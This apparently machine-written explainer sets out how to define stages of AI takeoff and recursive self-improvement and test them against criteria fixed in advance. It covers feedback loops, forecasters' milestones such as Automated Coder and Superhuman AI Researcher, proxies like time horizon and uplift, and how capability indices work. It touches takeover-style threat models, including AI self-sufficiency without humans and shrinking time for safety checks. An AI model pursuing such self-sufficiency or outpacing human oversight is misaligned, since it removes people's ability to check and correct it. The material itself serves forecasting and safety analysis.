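# Defining and testing the stages of AI takeoff with criteria fixed in advance

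## What a takeoff claim says and what would test it

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than their earlier trend, usually because AI systems are doing part of the research that produces the next AI systems. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving the AI systems that follow them, and in the strong sense they do it without human help. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in capabilities that some researchers expect RSI to cause. For sixty years these were ideas about the future, but some people now say that a takeoff has started. Observers can test such a claim if it is precise enough for evidence to show that it is false.

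### The feedback loop

A lab hands part of its research to its current model, first writing code and later running experiments. The same staff then finish more research in a month, so the next, better model comes sooner. That model does more of the research, or does it better, and its successor comes sooner still. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives one reason for concern, which is that each turn of the loop leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

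The argument dates from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

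This argument doesn't specify a speed, since it applies whether a machine needs ten years or a week to design its successor. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) partly fill this gap by splitting the loop into three, each with its own delay. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and factories need many months to adopt the designs and build up a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect labs to automate the software loop first, since it runs entirely on computers the labs already control.

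According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. People still chose the problems and judged which results to trust. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to such facts. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see only people working with better tools. Both groups can accept every figure about code and still disagree about what it implies.

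### Four claims that people run together

A person who announces a takeoff may mean any of four things:

1. AI helps research.
2. Progress is faster than before.
3. AI is the cause of the faster progress.
4. The speed-up feeds itself.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose the best model at an invented lab, Marlow, has gained 10 points a year on a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many standard tests, or benchmarks. Marlow then gives its engineers coding agents, which cut the time needed to write the code for an experiment from five days to one. AI is now helping with research, but Marlow's chips were already busy around the clock, so the lab runs the same 100 experiments that year and progress stays at 10 points.

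Real labs face the same obstacle. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI increased the flow of code, and cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that a process's overall speed is limited by the parts that have not sped up. Its best-known figure, that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, therefore does not measure progress. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was about 4 times as much output with AI as without, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the code figure to estimate that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

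Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, and it has to be large before the overall pace of progress doubles. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the uplift required using simple assumptions. Capability depends on training compute (the amount of computing used to train a model) and on software improvements. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Software improvements need both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips does not change, output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Later improvements are also harder to find, and Cotra's rough final figure is 10, which she calls very uncertain. On the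 same assumptions, doubling researchers' speed raises the overall pace by only about a quarter.

In Marlow's second year with agents, its staff invent a better training method, and the best model gains 20 points. The agents do no more than they did the year before, so AI is not the cause of the faster progress. Something like this may have happened across the industry in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. On those three, two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one about 2 to 3 times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new way of training and running models is enough to explain that pattern. The timing is also evidence against AI research help as the main cause, at least at Anthropic, where Claude still wrote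 only a tiny share of the code in 2024.

By the third year the new method yields no further gains, and without the agents Marlow would go back to gaining 10 points a year. But the agents now design and run experiments, and they get twice as much out of the same chips. The lab gains 20 points again, this time because of AI, and a chart of scores shows the same gain for the second and third years.

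Marlow then gains 20 points in each of the fourth and fifth years. Better agents add research effort every year, but each further improvement takes more effort to find, and the two effects cancel out. AI caused the speed-up, but that speed-up does not lead to another. For the fourth claim to hold, each 10-point step would have to take less time than the one before (six months, then five, then four) while Marlow's chips and staff grew no faster than they used to. According to Davidson and colleagues, progress keeps accelerating if doubling research input more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then comes sooner than the last. If the output less than doubles, automation brings an initial boost, and progress may then slow down again.

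Davidson and colleagues would still allow the term "intelligence explosion" for a very large boost of that kind, even without further acceleration. A takeoff as defined above likewise requires the second claim and usually involves the third, but can happen without the fourth. Someone who hears "takeoff" and assumes all four claims is assuming much more than the evidence for the first can support.

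### The parts of a testable criterion

A criterion is a written rule that specifies which observation, by which measure, counts as reaching a stage. It needs seven parts: a quantity, a data source, a baseline (the earlier rate of progress, for comparison), a cut-off, a minimum time the change must last, a deadline and a judge. If any part is missing, the claimant can escape a bad result. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether 20 points a year is double the old rate or barely above it. Without a minimum time, a single strong model is enough to meet the criterion. A claim with no deadline can never fail, because the event could still happen later. The judge matters most when money or policy depends on the answer. Anthropic makes a similar point about a coordinated pause in AI development, saying the agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

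The sentence "takeoff has begun" does badly against this list.

| Part | In "takeoff has begun" | One way to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Missing; test scores, research output or revenue would all fit | The highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Data source | Missing | The scores that Epoch AI publishes |
| Baseline | Missing; "begun" implies a change, but from what? | The average yearly gain over 2023 and 2024 |
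| Cut-off | Missing | At least twice the baseline |
| Length of time | Missing | Twelve months |
| Deadline | Half there; the tense implies "by today" | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Missing | A panel, named in advance, with no stake in the answer |

The right-hand column is just an illustration, and it tests only the second claim. A lab could meet the criteria in it through a new training method, as Marlow did in its second year.

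Prominent statements often have the same gaps. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as writing that it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". That statement gives a year but none of the other six parts. The technical literature does not always fill them in either. Davidson and colleagues, for example, set no minimum speed for an intelligence explosion and call any such line fairly arbitrary. They are right, but an arbitrary cut-off can still test a claim if everyone knows it beforehand and nobody moves it once the data are in.

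### Growth, doubling times and straight lines

Whether "twice the baseline" is a big change depends on the scale, which is easy to misread in this field. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. One example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Suppose the horizon is 1 hour today and doubles every seven months. It reaches 2 hours after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 8 after twenty-one. The successive gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so the curve bends sharply upward on an ordinary chart, but the old trend is only continuing because the doubling time has not changed.

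A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 4 to 8, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. With a doubling time of *d* months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Seven months gives a factor of about 3.3, and four months, Anthropic's figure for the recent trend in time horizons, gives 8. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates three and a half months, which gives a little under 11, though the post rounds this to 10. Halving the doubling time from seven months to three and a half makes the line twice as steep but squares the yearly factor (3.3 × 3.3 is about 11).

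An increase in the growth rate can also be hard to see on such a chart. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, and the line looks nearly straight. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026, so the doubling time fell from about seven months to four. A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does, and this is how Todd explains the change. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

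A capability index may also have a logarithm built into its score. Epoch AI fits the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to benchmark results alone, with no assumptions about computing power or release dates. The scale is linear, which according to Epoch AI means that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about need not be linear in those points. For example, an index could give a model with a time horizon of *H* hours a score of 100 + 5 × log₂(*H*), so that every doubling of the horizon adds 5 points. If a lab gained 10 points a year on this index, its score would rise in a straight line from 100 to 110, 120 and 130, while its time horizon would go from 1 hour to 4, 16 and 64. If the lab then started to gain 20 points a year, the horizon would grow 16-fold a year instead of 4-fold.

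The real index and the real time horizon do not follow such a neat formula, though Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of time horizons before looking for changes of pace, because the logarithm rises in a roughly straight line. The inputs to AI progress follow a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has needed about 1,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so two such jumps need a million times as much. Developers have had to expand their inputs exponentially just to keep capability rising at a steady rate, and to keep progress accelerating they would have to expand them faster than exponentially.

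### From argument to measurement

The question became practical in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, according to Cotra's summary, that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that five days later Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold for acceleration by AI.

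Testing claims like these takes ten steps, and the first three have to come before the data:

1. Define the stages of a takeoff as events that people can observe.
2. Choose what to measure.
3. Fix the baseline and the decision rule.
4. Look for changes of pace in past data.
5. Watch for a change while it is happening.
6. Tell a lasting trend from a jump at one release.
7. Find out whether AI caused the speed-up.
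8. Test whether the acceleration sustains itself.
9. Score dated scenarios against events.
10. Decide whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

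## Defining the stages so that they can be observed

Forecasters have proposed dozens of stages for an AI takeoff, and they rarely adopt each other's terms. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists the definitions published since Good's paper, and most of the terms appear in only one publication. Forecasters also use different cut-offs for similar ideas. In that list, the economist William Nordhaus sets the "Singularity" at economic growth of 20% a year, while Tom Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30%. World economic growth of 25% a year would meet only Nordhaus's definition.

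For any proposed stage, an observer needs to know who could see it happen, with what data, and how long afterwards. The observer also needs to know whether the definition rests on a counterfactual, meaning a comparison with a situation that never occurs, such as a company that fires all its engineers. Finally, the observer needs to know whether AI could reach the stage in one field, such as software, while remaining far from it in others.

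### Stages in the economy

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known test in 2018. As Kokotajlo reports it in an article for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

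Suppose world output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output multiplies by 2.2 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth in those four years is instead 3%, 4%, 6% and 30%, output multiplies by only about 1.5 before the year of doubling, and the takeoff is fast.

Anyone with output statistics can apply this test, and it involves no counterfactual. It covers the whole economy, so a boom in one industry can't satisfy it alone. It can also be compared with history. Kokotajlo looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before over a period four times as long, and found only two. One fell between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other fell between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for it are much thinner.

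The weakness of Christiano's test is that output may respond to AI very late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Under Christiano's test, that takeoff would count as fast. Short timelines make this outcome more likely. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, now expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. If those gains led to a one-year doubling of output that began in January 2029, the takeoff could count as slow only if output had already doubled over four years, for instance between 2024 and 2028. That can't happen if growth stays anywhere near its usual few per cent, however gradual the progress in AI. If output never doubles in a year, the test may never give a result.

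Davidson decided against defining takeoff by growth rates for much the same reason: bottlenecks could delay AI's effect on output or keep it small. In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he instead measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every person who does those tasks now.

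Davidson calls his starting point, when AI can do 20% of tasks, fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could push the share to 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. At 20%, he estimates, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable. He times AI research separately. In his simulations, the median interval is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research interval can be longer because it may start much earlier. If AI research is easier to automate, AI will already do most of it by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere.

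The definition depends on what organisations could do profitably, not on what they have done. Davidson admits that the share of tasks will be hard to measure and that the economy keeps adding new tasks. Benchmark scores can be a misleading substitute. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. An observer who treated a GDPval score as the share of tasks that AI can readily automate would have declared Davidson's interval over when it had perhaps not yet begun in the real economy.

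### Stages at which AI could replace people

Most recent definitions concern the staff of an AI company, since a software feedback loop would start there. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, uses five stages:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all the coding at a leading AI project and replace its entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the project's AI research and development, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
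- A Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) surpasses the project's best researcher by twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

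The model then adds budgets and comparisons to these phrases. An AC gets 5% of the company's computing power and has to match the output of all the human coders working without AI. A SAR gets 1% and has to match a staff in which every researcher has the research taste of the best one. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A TED-AI gets a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, and has to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time.

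The group also describes the first two stages by a choice a company would make. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. No company will ever face either choice, so nobody will be able to observe which option it would take.

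Under the group's earlier definition, an SAR had to match the best researchers if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The later definition dropped both factors, so an AI would need much less capability to fulfil a forecast of "SAR by 2028" under the new definition than under the old one.

The stages beyond SAR are even harder to observe. The model measures ability in standard deviations from the median researcher, and a SIAR must be three times as far above the median as the best researcher is. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, they are about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR must be about 9.3 above it. On a normal curve, roughly one person in 100 billion billion would be that able. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so no human comparison group could confirm such a score.

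Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, treats the automation of research as one threshold. Its "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, could substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. Eth and Davidson introduced the term to ask whether AI progress would then keep accelerating without more hardware, which is a separate question from whether ASARA exists. A later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, which Cunningham quotes, defines ASARA more strictly. It requires that each researcher could be replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for a total of 900 times the thinking time.

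In an April 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages by what would happen to a sector if either its humans or its AIs were removed. A sector reaches adequacy when it could first produce anything at all without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed progress up. Cotra applies all three stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, for six milestones in total. She separately defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This point falls between parity and supremacy.

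Suppose that at Marlow, the invented lab from the previous section, the staff and AIs together make 100 units of progress a month, the AIs alone would make 40, and the staff alone would make 30. Marlow has passed adequacy, because the AIs alone would make more than zero. It has also passed parity, because removing the AIs would cut progress by 70 units and removing the staff would cut it by 60. But it is far from full automation, because a 60% loss from removing the staff is well above the 25% threshold. The public sees at most the total of 100, and so does Marlow unless it experiments. Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed, because no lab would hand its research to AIs that could only just keep it going. She thought in April that labs had not yet reached adequacy in AI research, but said she would not be totally shocked to learn that they had. The AC definition applies the same comparison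 as parity, but only to coding.

A much later milestone is self-sufficiency, which Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The test requires more than ability, so a population might fail it if AI could run power plants but people still ran them and nobody had built the robots. Cotra calls this an advantage because she expects companies to automate their supply chains soon after AI makes it possible. Outsiders can count robots and jobs in factories and mines more easily than they can inspect a lab's research. But Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do scattered tasks and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she argues that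 self-sufficiency is close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Their forecasts differ enough that later events can at least show which was closer.

### Stages of self-improvement

Other work defines stages by the improvement process itself. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), which Dean Ball published in Hyperdimensional after METR's report on Anthropic, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Ball works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor autonomously. Ball considers METR's findings good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers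 and managers usually specified those tasks.

Weak recursion is useful as a description, but it can't date a takeoff, since by Ball's account AI has been a major input to AI development for years. Strong recursion is closer to a criterion, because an auditor with a company's records could look up who chose the research goals, selected the experiments and accepted the results. Those records could still miss strong recursion, which is defined by what AI "can" do, because a lab might keep people in all three roles even though its AI no longer needs them.

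Other writers draw the distinction differently. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who contrasts a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI can autonomously design its own successor, with a "prosaic" RSI, in which AI labs become more productive and the gains compound. Clark's maximalist version is close to Ball's strong recursion, but his prosaic version requires the gains to compound, while Ball's weak recursion does not. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace the humans who develop AI, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Despite its name, "easy" RSI is much nearer to Ball's strong recursion than to his weak one.

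*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives the most detailed criteria, modelled on a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning, memory and self-revision, and combines them into one capability score, *C*. The self-improvement coefficient κ (kappa) is the gain in *C* per unit of resources, or d*C*/d*R*, where *R* is the cumulative cost of computing, tools and operators' time. If *C* rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the system uses $2 million, κ is 0.03 per million dollars. If the owner spends the same money in half the time and gets the same result, progress per month doubles but κ stays the same, so κ separates better use of resources from faster spending.

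The levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, which Chojecki calls full artificial general intelligence. AAI-2 is the first level to require self-improvement. At this level, κ must stay above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, and the system must leave auditable records of its changes to itself. It must also keep 80% of its baseline score for seven days while the software around it changes and no human repairs it. AAI-3 requires κ to reach a cut-off, κ*, in several domains, and whoever applies the test must publish κ* before the audit period. The system must also find and adopt a new family of tools. AAI-4 requires performance at the level of human professionals in every family of tasks.

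Chojecki replaces the imagined company with an experiment. Evaluators compare the system before and after it changes itself, and run a frozen copy of the old version alongside. In one example the system rises from 0.78 to 0.84 and the frozen copy from 0.78 to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the 0.06 gain counts. Evaluators then undo the change, which should remove the gain. This is much better than asking a company what it would rather do. But the condition on κ at AAI-2 is weak, because any positive value in a single domain satisfies it. A scheduling agent that spent a week making small improvements to its own scripts could meet it without affecting the pace of AI research.

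### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the economic stages and anything that a released model can demonstrate. Checking almost any stage inside a lab requires the lab's own records. The delays in the table are rough estimates for an observer with full access to the relevant data.

| Stage | Source of the data | What to look at | Likely delay | Counterfactual? | Possible in one field alone? |
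|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's doubling test | Public | World output statistics | Months after the deciding year; perhaps years after the AI behind it | No | No |
| Davidson's 20% to 100% | Mostly public | Trials on sampled tasks; adoption by firms | A year or more | Yes | Yes |
| TED-AI and ASI | Public after release, company records before | Trials on a sample of remote jobs | Months after release | Yes | No |
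| Self-sufficient AI | Mostly public | Human jobs left in chip, power and robot production | Unclear; perhaps years | Yes | No |
| Automated Coder | Company records | Coding output without engineers and without AI | Months | Yes | Yes, coding |
| SAR, SIAR and ASARA | Company records | The same comparison for all AI research | Months | Yes | Yes, AI research |
| Cotra's milestones for AI research | Company records | Progress without humans and without AI | Months for parity; adequacy may go unseen | Yes | Yes, AI research |
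| Chojecki's AAI-2 | Company records | Logs of costs, scores and self-made changes | A week or more | No; a frozen copy gives the comparison | Yes |
| Ball's strong recursion | Company records | Who set goals, chose experiments and accepted results | Months | Partly | Yes, AI development |

Public data can be out of date even when they are accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone fit a one-time jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that a lasting acceleration is visible only with the unreleased internal models. Outside evaluators can narrow the gap between public and internal data, but the company still controls what everyone else sees. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind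 its estimate.

### From the Automated Coder to three proxies

Let *H* be the coding output of a lab's engineers without AI, *A* the output of its AI without engineers, and *B* the output of both together. The lab has an Automated Coder (AC) when *A* is at least as large as *H*. In normal operation the lab produces only *B*, so an outsider who wants to know whether it has an AC needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the counterfactual comparison of *A* with *H*.

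The share of code that AI writes is a poor stand-in because it measures only who typed the lines in *B* and leaves *A* and *H* unknown.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offers three better candidates: time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. Each needs a cut-off before it can serve as a criterion.

Time horizon is the easiest to read from public data. Kokotajlo's median guess for the AC cut-off is a horizon of one year on coding tasks, at 80% reliability. This cut-off can give a false alarm when the test tasks are unusually easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that AI will reach horizons of years to decades on such tasks, at 50% reliability, by the end of 2026. Its author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Suppose a model can rebuild a large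 program when an automatic test confirms each step, but goes wrong when nobody has specified what the program should do. Its measured horizon could pass one year while the lab still needs engineers for the unspecified work.

The cut-off is also uncertain. Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one in early 2026 because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. A forecaster can reasonably revise an opinion this way, but in a test it would mean changing the criterion after seeing some of the results. The AI Futures Project is not sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

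Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI, or *B*/*H*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer this proxy, and Kokotajlo sets the cut-off at 20. Suppose AI does 95% of the engineers' work almost instantly, but only people can do the other 5%. A 100-hour job then takes 5 hours, so uplift is 20 and meets the cut-off for an AC. But without engineers the last 5% never gets done, so *A* is nearly zero and the lab has no AC. A lab can also have an AC when uplift is low. If engineers alone and AI alone would each finish 100 features a month, and together they finish 200, then *A* equals *H* and the lab has an AC with an uplift of only 2. The right cut-off depends on how far people and AI can do each other's tasks, which uplift alone does not measure.

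Uplift is also hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because of who took part, and a survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged 4. In the update's simple model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, and Kokotajlo's median guess for the doubling time is five months. At that rate, uplift would take about 13 months to reach 20 from a starting value of 4, and about 44 months from 1.04.

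Revenue could serve as a proxy because an AI able to replace software engineers would be worth an enormous amount to customers, and revenue is public for companies that publish accounts. An observer might set the cut-off at, say, $500 billion a year for one AI developer (an invented figure). This proxy fails if the lab uses its best model only internally. An AC that spends all its time on the lab's own research brings in nothing directly, so revenue stays below the cut-off while *A* passes *H*.

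Revenue can also rise without any change in capability, for example when a company moves chips from research to serving customers. Lifland and his co-authors found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If revenue doubled for purely commercial reasons, that relationship would wrongly suggest a gain of 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress at the 15 points a year they assumed.

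All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date for AC, which he took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three and, according to a note to the update, the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views. But the proxies fail for different reasons, so an observer could fix all three cut-offs in advance and announce a provisional AC only once at least two have been met.

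A lab could do better by running the comparison on a small scale. For three months, Marlow could give matched projects to engineers without AI, to AI without engineers, and to both together, to measure *A*, *H* and *B*. The trial would still overstate *A* slightly, because the agents would be working with code and plans that people elsewhere in the lab had written. But a measured *A* with a known bias is far more useful than an executive's opinion about whether the company would rather keep its engineers or its AI.

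### Why the stages do not form a ladder

The order of stages in a list is usually a prediction. AI could reach a later stage before an earlier one, so the highest stage reached doesn't necessarily show how far AI has come. In a few cases the definitions guarantee the order. For example, the AI Futures Project requires every SAR to qualify as an AC, so a SAR can't arrive before an AC.

AI can skip a stage because capabilities can jump from one model to the next. If Marlow's January model falls short of an AC and its June model qualifies as a SAR, both stages have the same date. Anyone waiting to see an AC before preparing for a SAR would then get no warning. Stages also overlap. By Davidson's estimates, AI research may be most of the way through its interval from 20% to 100% when the wider economy is only starting its own.

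AI may also gain abilities in the opposite order to the list. The AI Futures Project places the automation of coding before the automation of research taste. But in August 2026 Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, when none of the forecasters thought AI had fully automated coding. If taste comes first, no stage on the list will mark its arrival, because an AI with superb taste can't count as a SAR until it can also do all the coding. The economic test could be met last, since a superintelligence could exist before world output has doubled in either four years or one.

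Reporting only the highest level a system reaches makes this worse. Chojecki's procedure starts at AAI-4 and works down until the system passes every condition for a level. An AI that equalled human professionals in every field but never modified itself would rank at AAI-1, because AAI-2, AAI-3 and AAI-4 all require self-revision. A much less capable system that improves itself in one domain would rank higher.

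It is safer to record each stage separately, with its own date and a status of reached, not reached or unknown. The "unknown" status matters because some stages, such as Cotra's adequacy, could pass without anyone being able to tell. Mowshowitz similarly says in a later post that RSI has no single starting moment, though it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. Forecasters who predict a gap between two stages should also say in advance how they will score a model that reaches both on the same day.

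## Choosing what to measure

AI labs use chips and staff time to develop better training methods, which lead to better models and eventually to effects on the economy. An observer can measure a takeoff at any point along this path. Measures near the start give earlier warning, but a busy research team may not produce a better model. Those near the end are closer to what most people care about, but they show a change only after it is well underway.

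| Measure | Leads or lags capability | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: chips, staff, spending | Leads by months or years | Companies; outsiders estimate from accounts and chip sales | Spending rises when prices do |
| AI's share of the work | Leads | Companies | AI may do more of the work that was never the bottleneck |
| Researcher uplift | Leads | Companies and the organisers of trials | People misjudge their own speed |
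| Algorithmic efficiency | Leads slightly | Companies; outsiders estimate from released models | The answer depends on the scale of the comparison |
| Model capability | The result itself | Public for released models, companies for internal ones | Tests become too easy, or cover only tidy tasks |
| Economic effect | Lags by months or years | Mostly public | Adoption and prices change for other reasons |

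Whether an indicator is leading depends on which event it is used to predict. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to measure that automation and warn that many of these measures lag. Both are right, because a record of how much work AI did last month is available before the next model but after the automation it measures.

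Inputs are the easiest measures to count but the hardest to interpret. Suppose Marlow spends $6 billion of its $10 billion research budget, or 60%, on computing. Chan and colleagues would take a rising share as a possible sign that AI is replacing labour. But if chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, computing costs $9 billion out of $13 billion, and its share rises to 69% without any automation. Headcount can also mislead, because a lab may hire more people just before full automation, when the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck.

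Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power a lab needs to reach a fixed score. If this year's methods need half as much as last year's, efficiency has doubled. The figure varies with the size of the model. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Efficiency can also improve while the best achievable score stays the same.

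OpenAI has proposed a measure from partway through the process called log-perplexity, which is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of held-out text. Lower is better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The measure covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, though it was far more capable. Someone tracking only log-perplexity would have missed most of the progress of those years.

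### How a capability index is computed

Most claims of faster progress rest on model capability, and benchmarks don't share a scale. A score of 70% on school mathematics and 20% on research mathematics can't simply be averaged, least of all when different models took different tests. A capability index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models at the same time. In the two-parameter version, which Epoch AI used for a mathematics index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

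σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

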